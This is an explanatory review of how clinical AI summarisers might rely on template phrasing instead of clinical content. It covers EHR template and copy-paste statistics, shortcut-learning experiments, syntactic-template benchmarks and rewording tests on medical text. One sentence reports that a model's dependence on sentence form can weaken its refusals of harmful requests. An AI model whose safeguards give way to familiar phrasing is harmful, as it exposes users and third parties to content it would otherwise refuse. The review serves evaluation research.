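# Testing clinical AI summarisation tools for reliance on template phrasing

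## What does it mean for a clinical summariser to rely on template phrasing?

A clinical summariser is software that condenses a patient's record or turns a consultation into a note. Current products do this with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Hospitals want these tools partly because records have grown longer. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) found that the median outpatient note at one American academic centre grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018.

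Much of the text in clinical records is standard wording, not written for the individual patient. A tool can summarise it accurately by tracking what the sentences mean for this patient, or by having learned what usually accompanies such sentences. A tool relies on template phrasing when its output depends on the form of the wording where it should depend on the clinical content.

### What the tools take in and what they write

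Record summarisers work from existing notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, built into its software. The physician picks from the patient's hospital discharge summaries, emergency department notes and outpatient notes, and OpenAI's GPT-4 returns a short summary of them. Every user got the same fixed prompt. The version that ten physicians tried at UC San Diego in 2024 could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), input and output together, so a few long notes could reach the limit. Newer models can handle far more.

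A discharge-summary drafter summarises a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, evaluated Epic's drafter at a Dutch academic hospital. The tool receives the patient's demographic data, principal problem, problem list and coded clinical events, plus a preset selection of notes in date order. Laboratory results, vital signs and imaging reach the model only if a note mentions them. The tool writes the "hospital course" section in Dutch and uses the same standard prompt for every specialty. In routine use at that hospital, physicians must review and edit the draft.

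In an ambient scribe, a microphone picks up the consultation, speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft depends on instructions about the note's format as well as on the transcript. Some products also draw on the existing health record and write referral letters or suggest clinical codes, according to the second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of American hospitals using Epic had adopted an ambient AI tool by June 2025.

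Standard wording appears at different points in different tools. Record summarisers and discharge drafters receive pages of it as input. A scribe's input is mostly messy, unscripted conversation, and the standard form is in the note it has to fill in.

### Three things called a template

**Template text** is standard wording that the record system or a shortcut inserts into a note, and that nobody typed for that patient. A typical example is "Moves all 4 extremities", a line from a ready-made description of a normal physical examination.

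A **syntactic template** is a frequent sequence of parts of speech. This sense of the term comes from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), which studies how language models pick up such sequences from their training data. For example, "Patient denies chest pain" and "Patient reports chest pain" state opposite facts but share the sequence noun, verb, noun, noun. A doctor who types either sentence by hand, rather than inserting template text, is still using a syntactic template.

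An **output template** is the set of headings and fields that a tool is told to fill when it writes a note. The best known is SOAP (Subjective, Objective, Assessment, Plan). In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, psychiatrists in Dubai chose a standard psychiatric template in the scribe before each consultation, and the scribe laid out its draft to match. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* complained that "being limited to SOAP feels restrictive".

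It is reasonable for a person or a model to use a template. The heading "Allergies" shows what the next line is about, and a tool that ignored it would be worse. Templates become a problem when a heading, stock phrase or sentence pattern determines what the summary states, rather than the clinical facts.

### How standard wording gets into a note

The most common shortcut in Epic is the SmartPhrase, or dot phrase. The clinician types a period and a short code, and Epic inserts a prepared statement, form or table into the note, as *Evolution of a Project to Improve Inpatient-to-Outpatient Dermatology Care Transitions* explains. The inserted block can contain drop-down menus and links that pull in data from elsewhere in the record, such as the patient's age, vital signs or recent laboratory values. Templates can also add text without a code. The family medicine clinic in *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M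 Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* set up a rule in its note template that adds another block of standard text when the visit's diagnoses include an annual physical examination.

Doctors also reuse text by copying earlier notes. A doctor writing today's progress note often starts from yesterday's and may not update everything that has changed. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied passages of 173 intensive-care notes against orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 149 of the notes. One note still contained the statement that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, although the measurement had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

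Template text can be false in much the same way. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* gives the examples of an automatic review of systems (the checklist of symptoms) that records "no chest pain" for a patient who came in with chest pain, and a ready-made physical examination that records "moves all 4 extremities" for a patient with an amputation. According to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, these two sections are the most prone to such errors in emergency notes because clinicians so often let the software fill them in.

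These are errors in the record, and a tester must distinguish them from errors by the tool. If a summary repeats "moves all 4 extremities" from a note with nothing else about the limbs, it is faithful to the note even though the statement is false. In template reliance, by contrast, the note contains the right fact, but the tool fails to carry it into the summary because of the note's wording.

### How much of the record is standard wording

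Epic logs where each character in a note came from, so researchers can measure how much of the note was templated, copied or typed. Rule and colleagues used these logs to study 644,917 notes from outpatient office visits in 2017 and 2018, across 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University. In 2018 the average note was 55.9% templated, 14.7% copied and 29.4% typed. Grattan and colleagues did the same for 60,127 daily progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in a single medical intensive care unit at the same university. They compared residents (doctors in training) with attendings (the senior doctors in charge) and found that half the text in residents' notes was copied, while attendings copied much less and relied on templates instead.

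| Study | Notes | Typed | Copied | Templated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colleagues | Outpatient office visits, 2018 | 29.4% | 14.7% | 55.9% |
| Grattan and colleagues, residents | Intensive care, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Grattan and colleagues, attendings | Intensive care, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% |

In these figures, "templated" covers everything the system generated automatically, including linked data. A potassium value pulled into the note counts as templated, even though it is specific to that patient. So 55.9% is an upper estimate of the share of standard wording, and nobody has measured how much too high it is. In the intensive-care study, "typed" includes dictation. A ready-made sentence that a resident pastes forward from yesterday's note presumably counts as copied, which would lower the templated share.

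The 17% figure for copied text in attendings' notes also needs some care, because the same paper reports 5% for both 2017 and 2022. Its yearly shares for typed, copied and templated text do not add up to 100%, so they are probably medians. If so, a minority of heavily copied notes would explain the difference between 5% and 17%.

Both studies come from one university, but there is some support from elsewhere. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which 18% of the text was typed, 46% copied and 36% templated, close to the residents' split. The team also built software at Stanford to remove copied and templated text, and found that the shares depend heavily on the type of note. In a sample of 1,000 patients, templated text made up 62% of patient instructions and 59% of discharge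 instructions, while progress notes had the largest copied share, at 37%. Those percentages do not belong in the table, because the software counted only stretches of at least 50 characters. "Moves all 4 extremities" has 23, so the software would not count it unless the surrounding text also matched the template.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured repetition in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and 50.1% of all words fell in such a run. This measure doesn't identify where the text came from. A template sentence counts as new the first time it enters a patient's record and as duplicate each time after that.

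By any count, a tool that summarises hospital notes works mostly on text that nobody typed specifically for those notes. Summarisers could therefore rely on template phrasing, but this does not show that any of them do.

### Shortcuts, shifts and a test that cannot fail

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training examples, instead of the feature that makes the answer right. Shaib and colleagues mention image models that made mistakes because they associated what a picture shows with its background colour. Their own study concerns sentence structure. A model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. Zewe's MIT News article on the study lists summarising clinical notes among the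 tasks whose reliability could suffer, but this is an extrapolation, since the experiments used factual questions and other general language tasks.

A shortcut does no visible harm as long as the feature it relies on keeps appearing alongside the content that matters. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was built or tested on and the data it is used on, exposes the shortcut. For example, a hospital might redesign its admission template or buy a tool that the vendor tuned on other hospitals' notes. The shift may be quite local. In the Oregon intensive care unit, residents and attendings wrote about the same patients in the same software, but the make-up of their notes was still very different.

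An ordinary accuracy test can miss this reliance. In an invented example, a clinic's template records smoking on its own line, "Tobacco use: former smoker". Tool A works out the patient's smoking history from whatever the note contains, while Tool B has learned to find the label "Tobacco use:" and copy the two words after it. The clinic tests both on 200 fresh notes from patients new to both tools, and both get the smoking history right every time. Every note has the label, so the tools' answers cannot differ, and testing 2,000 more notes from the same clinic would give the same result.

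Published evaluations seldom test a model on data from institutions or populations that played no part in its development. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only two did so. Even a test at another hospital would not show whether the summariser relies on the label if that hospital's template used the same one.

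### Two ways to fail

Tool B can fail in two ways. One is to miss a fact because the wording has changed. If a note says "She used to smoke but has given it up", the tool finds no label and leaves out the smoking history. To check for this failure, a tester can run an **invariance test**, which involves rewording the note without changing the clinical facts and checking that the facts in the summary stay the same.

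If Tool B is given the line "Tobacco use: former smoker, relapsed in March", it copies "former smoker" and misses the relapse. A **content-change test** checks for this kind of error, in which familiar wording contains an unusual fact. The tester changes a single clinical fact, leaves the wording around it alone, and checks that the summary changes to match. A more realistic example is a block of a dozen normal examination findings in which the doctor has edited one to say that the patient "moves 3 extremities". A model trained on thousands of copies of the unedited block may well write that the examination was normal. Kuhn lists "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns" among the faults that can arise when a scribe's model writes the note, but doesn't say how often it happens.

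Neither test is much use alone. A tool that wrote "former smoker" for every patient would pass an invariance test on former smokers, because rewording would never change its output. A tool that changed its summary after every edit, relevant or not, would do well on a test of content changes.

In the San Diego evaluation of a real product, physicians reported errors that resemble both failures. One noted that a patient's kidney transplant work-up appeared in the notes but was missing from the summary. Another found that aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was recorded as "severe" at a cardiology visit but described as moderate in the summary. It is unknown whether phrasing contributed to either error. Kahl and colleagues collected comments on summaries of unaltered notes, and the missing transplant work-up could be explained just as well by the fixed prompt, which was the same for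 emergency and primary care doctors. To find out, someone would have to reword the transplant sentence, run the same note again, and check whether the work-up appeared in the summary.

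## What have experiments shown about models that follow sentence structure?

Researchers outside medicine have often run the kind of experiment needed to investigate the missing transplant work-up. They change a sentence's form or its meaning, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

### Shortcuts in language inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without working out who paid whom if it answers yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. That rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

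They also looked for two narrower rules. Under the first, a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". In a clinical note, the second rule would make "return if fever develops" imply that the patient has a fever.

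In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261 went against it, so training did little to steer models away from the rule. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs, with the rules giving the wrong answer for half of them, and tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then among the strongest. All four had scored well on MNLI's own test. On the new pairs, they were almost always right where the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed. Guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Adding similar pairs to the training data made the failures less severe.

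Newer models do better when the prompt includes worked examples. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on the same pairs and on other inference tests. Accuracy was poor on nearly all of the tests without worked examples, and adding one example raised it substantially. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the poor scores may partly reflect a failure to identify the task.

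### Sentence patterns in what models write

Language models also write in stock patterns. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled every word in a set of texts with its part of speech and treated the 100 most frequent sequences of these labels as that set's syntactic templates. When models summarised film reviews, on average 95% of their summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with 46% of summaries written by people.

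The difference was much smaller in medical writing. For Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a treatment, the figures were 88% for models and 83% for people, because people also write those reviews to a formula. The patterns seem to come from the training data. About three quarters of the templates that OLMo-7B produced also appeared in a sample of its training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences.

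A formulaic sentence can still be true, so these counts don't show that templates cause errors. To test whether they do, researchers have to pair a template with content that doesn't usually appear in it.

### Domain, template and entity

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues describe each prompt by its **domain** (the subject area, such as geography or cuisine), its **template** (the sequence of parts of speech) and its **entities** (the particular things involved, such as Paris and France).

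Suppose nearly every training question with the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?" is about geography. A model could then answer "France" from the pattern and the word "Paris", without using the rest of the question. It would answer incorrectly if a question about Parisian food had the same pattern. The paper calls such a pattern a template, and describes a template as spuriously predictive of a domain when it is much more common in that domain than in the whole dataset.

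To detect this, Shaib and colleagues put each prompt into five settings:

| Setting | Example | Same meaning? | Same template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | No | Yes |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Yes | No |

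A model that works from meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts, and should not do so for the other two. The paper turns part of this into a formula, which it calls the risk for a domain *d*:

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,t,e)\sim X_d}\big(\mathbb{E}_{p^-}M(e\mid p^-) + \mathbb{E}_{p^+}M(e\mid p^+)\big)$$

Here *p*, *t* and *e* are a prompt, its template and its entities, drawn from the examples *X* in domain *d*. *M* is the probability that the model gives the expected entity. The superscript minus marks prompts with broken meaning (antonym and disfluent), and the plus marks prompts that keep both meaning and template (exact and synonym). *R* therefore runs from 0 to 2. The paper counts a model as relying on templates when it does well on the meaning-preserving prompts and its *R* is much higher in-domain, where a template appears with its usual subject matter,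 than cross-domain, where it appears with another domain's entities.

Because *R* is a sum, different behaviours can produce the same gap. For example, a model that answers no cross-domain prompts has a gap of 1 whether it correctly answers all the sensible in-domain prompts and none of the nonsensical ones, or half of each. The formula also leaves out the paraphrase setting, even though that is the closest of the five to an invariance test on a clinical note.

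### Training the shortcut into a model

Shaib and colleagues first built a dataset that was certain to contain the shortcut. They took pairs of entities from a database derived from Wikipedia, covering 17 kinds of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own template. The template for the country a place is in was "{subject} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {object}", and the model had to supply the object. The wording is deliberately vague so that no word, such as "located", reveals the subject area.

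They then trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose training data are public, on 21,606 such examples. The versions had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). For the cross-domain test, they put, for example, a place and its country into the sentence that had always accompanied musical or literary genres. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned versions, in-domain and then cross-domain.

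| OLMo-2 Instruct | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

If we treat these accuracies as probabilities and weight each setting equally, the 7-billion-parameter model has an *R* of about 1.48 in-domain and 0.85 cross-domain. The base versions gave similar results. Across all six models, accuracy on the exact wording fell by an average of 0.51 when the template came from another domain, and the drop was no smaller for larger models.

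The paper's best-known example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", shows that a model can answer nonsense correctly, but the six models in this experiment usually did not. In the disfluent column, their accuracy on nonsense with the familiar template was between 0.07 and 0.28, and switching to another domain's template did not lower it. These results fit poorly with Zewe's report, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that models often gave the correct answer even to "complete nonsense".

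So the case for form overriding meaning rests on the antonym prompts, where the models did almost as well as on the exact wording, but these prompts reverse the meaning only weakly. For countries, the prompt was "{subject} is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with {object}". Lacking detachment means, if anything, being attached, so a careful reader might well complete the sentence for Paris with "France". Another example in the paper, where the subject "rarely connects to" the object, is a clearer reversal, but the paper doesn't report scores for individual wordings. Shaib and colleagues also point out that at 13 billion parameters the antonym score fell less than the synonym score in the cross-domain test. They suggest that the model relies on syntax more when the meaning is unclear, but a smaller fall would more naturally suggest that it relies on syntax less in those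 cases.

A deeper problem is that the vague sentences say only that two things are associated, so the model has to infer from the template whether to supply a country, a capital or a category. Given "United Kingdom" in the sentence used for countries, the model answered "England", which was scored as wrong because the expected answer was "London". Given "Catalonia" in the sentence used for categories, it answered "province", where the expected answer was "Spain". Both answers are reasonable given how each template was used in training. The experiment shows that models will use sentence form as a cue when little else is informative, but not that they prefer form when the words also make the meaning clear, as they usually do in a clinical note.

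The paraphrase column is easier to interpret. An in-domain paraphrase tests the same fact in different wording, so the exact score minus the paraphrase score is roughly equivalent to a wording gap. This difference was 0.40 for the smallest instruction-tuned model, 0.17 for the middle one and 0.10 for the largest. It was smaller in larger models, although size did not reduce the cross-domain drop.

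Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found a comparable effect with a different cue. They invented profiles of 20,000 people, linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace with adjustable strength, and trained small models on the profiles. As the link grew stronger, the models became worse at recalling facts about the people they had trained on, and models with up to a billion parameters were no more resistant than smaller ones. Methods that use low confidence to detect false answers also became less effective. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a model to sound unsure when it has followed a shortcut.

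Both experiments tested facts that the model had to recall from training. A summariser is given the fact in the note, which ought to make the task easier, but neither experiment shows by how much.

### A benchmark for finished models

Shaib and colleagues chose the training examples in the synthetic experiment. They devised a three-step test for finished models, whose training they did not control.

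1. Collect templates, either from a training set that used fixed wordings or with software that finds frequent part-of-speech sequences.
2. Combine every input with every template, and write synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each.
3. Run the exact versions and sort them by result. If the model gets Paris right with templates 1, 2 and 4, those count as in-domain for Paris, and templates 3 and 5 count as cross-domain. Then compare the two groups on the other four settings.

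The sorting is a substitute for knowing which templates went with which subject matter in training. Inputs that the model gets right with every template drop out, since they have no cross-domain half. The paper then matches the scores to a set of behaviour profiles:

| Behaviour | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task not learned | Low | Low |
| Correct | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
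| Memorised entities | High on everything | High on everything |
| Memorised prompts | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Words tied to a domain | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low on everything |
| Syntax tied to a domain | High on exact and synonym, and also on antonym and disfluent | Large drop |

The test material came from FlanV2, a collection that wraps existing datasets in fixed instructions. The tasks were labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral (Sentiment140), language inference with three possible labels (e-SNLI), and summarising news articles (Newsroom, reported in an appendix). Guessing would score about 0.33 on the two labelling tasks. The models were OLMo-2-7B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. The paper gives no Newsroom scores for Llama-4-Maverick.

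| Task | Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| e-SNLI | OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
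| | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Newsroom | OLMo-2-7B | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.39 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.81 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

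Shaib and colleagues take the drops in the synonym column as evidence that large commercial models rely on syntax tied to a domain. By their own profiles, a model that does so should also score high in-domain on antonyms and nonsense. But on Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 and 0.50 on antonyms and below chance on nonsense, which looks more like reliance on words tied to a domain. GPT-4o's results on e-SNLI fit none of the profiles, because it did far better with nonsensical instructions than with sensible ones.

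The paper also reports that dependence on sentence form can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### The news-summary test

Newsroom is the paper's closest task to clinical summarisation, and GPT-4o's scores on it are the best match for the syntax profile. With familiar instructions, GPT-4o passed 81% of the time on synonyms, 63% on antonyms and 52% on nonsense, and all three figures fell by at least 27 points cross-domain. The paraphrase score fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

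Summaries passed if their ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, reached a cut-off placed at a natural break in the scores. A summary could therefore pass with a key fact wrong if it contained most of the reference's phrases, or fail despite being accurate because it used different words.

In all three FlanV2 tasks, the test also varied only the templates, which are instructions, and left the tweet, sentence pair or article unchanged. The paper includes no test on clinical notes. In the hospital product that Kahl and colleagues evaluated, the instruction was fixed and the notes varied, so a clinical version of the test would have to reword the notes instead.

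### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The sorting step probably creates part of the gap that the benchmark measures. A hypothetical model that ignores sentence structure can show how. It labels 100 tweets, half of them clear and half ambiguous, and under any instruction it gets 90% of the clear ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones right. With the exact instruction, it labels about 60 tweets correctly, 45 clear and 15 ambiguous, and these become the in-domain group. The other 40 are mostly ambiguous. With a synonym instruction, it then scores about 0.75 on the in-domain group and 0.38 on the rest. This gap of 0.37 equals OLMo-2-7B's on Sentiment140, even though sentence structure has no effect on the hypothetical model.

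Removing the inputs that a model gets right with every template only partly helps. With five templates, the invented model would still show a gap of about 0.23. The real size of this effect is unknown, because it depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty. With OLMo-2, a tester could avoid the problem by using the public training data to look up which instructions actually accompanied each dataset, and sorting by that. The synthetic experiment doesn't have this problem, because its design fixed the domains in advance.

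Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, met a similar difficulty with school mathematics problems. They took the questions that five small open models had got wrong, had a language model rewrite each one to match the sentence structure of a question the tested model had solved, and asked again. Mistral-7B's accuracy on one set rose from 48% to 60%. But they re-asked only the failed questions, so the score could not fall. The models might have answered some questions correctly after any rewording, or because the rewrite made the problem simpler. To find out, the researchers would have needed to rewrite the correctly answered questions too, and to include a comparison rewrite that did not copy a familiar structure.

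The benchmark's test sets also appear to be small. The paper doesn't report their sizes or give error bars, but GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one eighth, and its cross-domain scores on Newsroom are all multiples of one tenth. If those sets held eight and ten prompts, a single answer would change a score by at least 0.10.

A model can also answer a bad prompt correctly for other reasons. One that has memorised that Paris goes with France will say "France" whatever the sentence. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's e-SNLI results, which hardly changed between domains, as memorisation of this kind. But the model may instead have worked out the task. The printed Sentiment140 prompts still contain the tweet and the three possible labels when the instruction is an antonym, and a person given those with a garbled question could guess what was wanted.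 In all three printed sample responses to one such instruction, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o-mini named the attitude as though the "not" were absent. It may have depended on a familiar sentence form, or it may have guessed that the questioner wanted the attitude. Ignoring "not" in a clinical note would be an error in either case, because the word can reverse a diagnosis.

Scoring methods can also make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, with 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2 appeared very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in accuracy between versions. The standard deviation was only 0.005 when an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, marked the written answers instead.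 Human graders who checked a sample of answers still found some sensitivity. They gave 73% of questions the same verdict under all 12 versions, but the wording made a difference at least once for the other 27%.

This applies most directly to the Newsroom scores, because ROUGE-2 penalises a correct summary for using unexpected words. On the two labelling tasks, the software searched each response for the correct label. This method allows more variation in wording, but it could also count a response as correct if it mentions the right label while choosing another.

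Shaib and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They cannot confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4 was trained on FlanV2, so they call those results speculative. Of the models compared, they could check this only for OLMo-2-7B. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might notice that a question makes no sense.

### Evidence from newer models

There is no known replication of the benchmark on models from 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-4 are now old, so the scores above can't be used to estimate how current products perform. Some newer studies of prompt wording are relevant, but they did not isolate sentence structure.

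*Brittlebench* (2026) describes tests of leading commercial and open models on prompts reworded without changing their meaning. Performance still varied with the wording, across model sizes and reasoning settings, and rewording could change which model scored higher. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) puts the largest loss of accuracy in those tests at 12%. These results are the best available sign that the problem persists in newer models.

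Text unrelated to the task can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) that had nothing to do with the questions but raised accuracy. They excluded any prompt that used task vocabulary. With these prompts, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, one of them made up of medical exam questions, compared with 60% for a standard instruction to reason step by step. The smallest version of Qwen3.5 gained nothing over the standard instruction.

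These prompts were selected through a deliberate search, so the result shows how much wording can affect a model but doesn't measure how much it does in ordinary use. The fixed prompt in a hospital product could still help or hurt performance for reasons that nobody can see by reading it. If a vendor changes that prompt, the hospital has reason to repeat its tests, even if the new instructions seem to mean the same thing.

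## Does wording change what models do with clinical text?

In the experiments most relevant to summarisers, researchers reword the clinical text but keep its facts fixed. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, but nearly all of them asked models to choose a grade, a diagnosis or a next step rather than write a summary.

### Training on one style of note

The clearest effect comes from eye care. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built small models that choose among fixed answers to questions such as how severe a patient's diabetic eye disease is. For training data, they generated structured cases with details such as the number of haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, and computed the correct grade from published rules. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then wrote each case as a clinical note without stating the grade. In a separate call, it extracted the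 findings from the note, and the team kept the note only if every value matched the original case.

A pilot compared two versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained to grade diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration and thyroid eye disease. One version was trained only on standard notes, and the other on the same notes plus one paraphrase of each case. DeepSeek wrote the paraphrases using the project's prompt, which gave it two rewriting instructions per case, such as spelling out numbers or describing the left eye first. The table shows both versions' accuracy on new cases and, for comparison, that of two models not trained on these notes.

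| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard notes and paraphrases | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Paraphrased by DeepSeek | 83.0% | 99.5% | 84.7% | 93.1% |
| Paraphrased by an unseen generator | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 92.0% |

The version trained only on standard notes performed better than both comparison models on familiar wording but worse than both on unfamiliar wording. A tester who had only standard notes would have chosen it over the other two.

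DeepSeek wrote both the training paraphrases and the first set of test paraphrases, so the second version might have scored 99.5% by learning how DeepSeek paraphrases. Qwen3.8-Flash, a model from another family whose paraphrases were not used in training, wrote the last test set. The second version scored 97.4% on that set, so most of the improvement carried over to a different writer. This is only a partial control, since Qwen is also a language model and its notes may have little in common with what a hurried doctor types. The second version was also trained on twice as many notes per case, and the pilot had no version trained on two standard notes per case. The extra text could explain some of the gain, but varied wording seems the more likely cause, because training on standard notes alone had already raised accuracy on standard wording to 99.6%.

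Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points between the first row and the last, and Jev 1.13, a commercial model of undisclosed size, lost 0.7. Neither model had been trained on the standard notes, so neither started with an advantage on that wording. Many of their errors came from misapplying the grading rules. For example, Jev called retinopathy severe when only three of the four quarters of the retina had more than 20 haemorrhages.

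Size might also have helped Qwen, but the full benchmark, which covers 11 grading systems, suggests that training matters more. It includes MedJev, another model with 0.8 billion parameters, which was trained to extract clinical variables but not on these notes. MedJev scored 43.6% on standard notes and 42.8% on each kind of paraphrase. This is weak evidence, because accuracy that low has less room to fall.

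Liu and colleagues used paraphrases to train all their final models. For questions about clinical decisions, they also penalised a model for giving different answers to different wordings of a case. The penalty raised the smallest model's accuracy on decisions from 79.7% to 80.3%. Its accuracy on diagnoses rose from 65.9% to 68.9%, or about five more correct answers out of 164.

The pilot is most relevant to a vendor that tunes a summariser on notes from a few hospitals. A product that sends notes to a general model with a fixed prompt, such as the product Kahl and colleagues evaluated, is more like the two comparison models. The small losses in those two models are reassuring, but only for grading eye disease from short synthetic notes.

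### Sentence structure and vocabulary

The eye-care paraphrases could change vocabulary, number format and the order of findings together, so the pilot can't show which of these mattered. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tried to separate vocabulary from structure, using 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions per condition and five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. "Lexical" changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and "syntactic" changes were supposed to alter sentence structure. The share of valid responses fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points after lexical changes and by 4.6 to 5.8 after syntactic ones.

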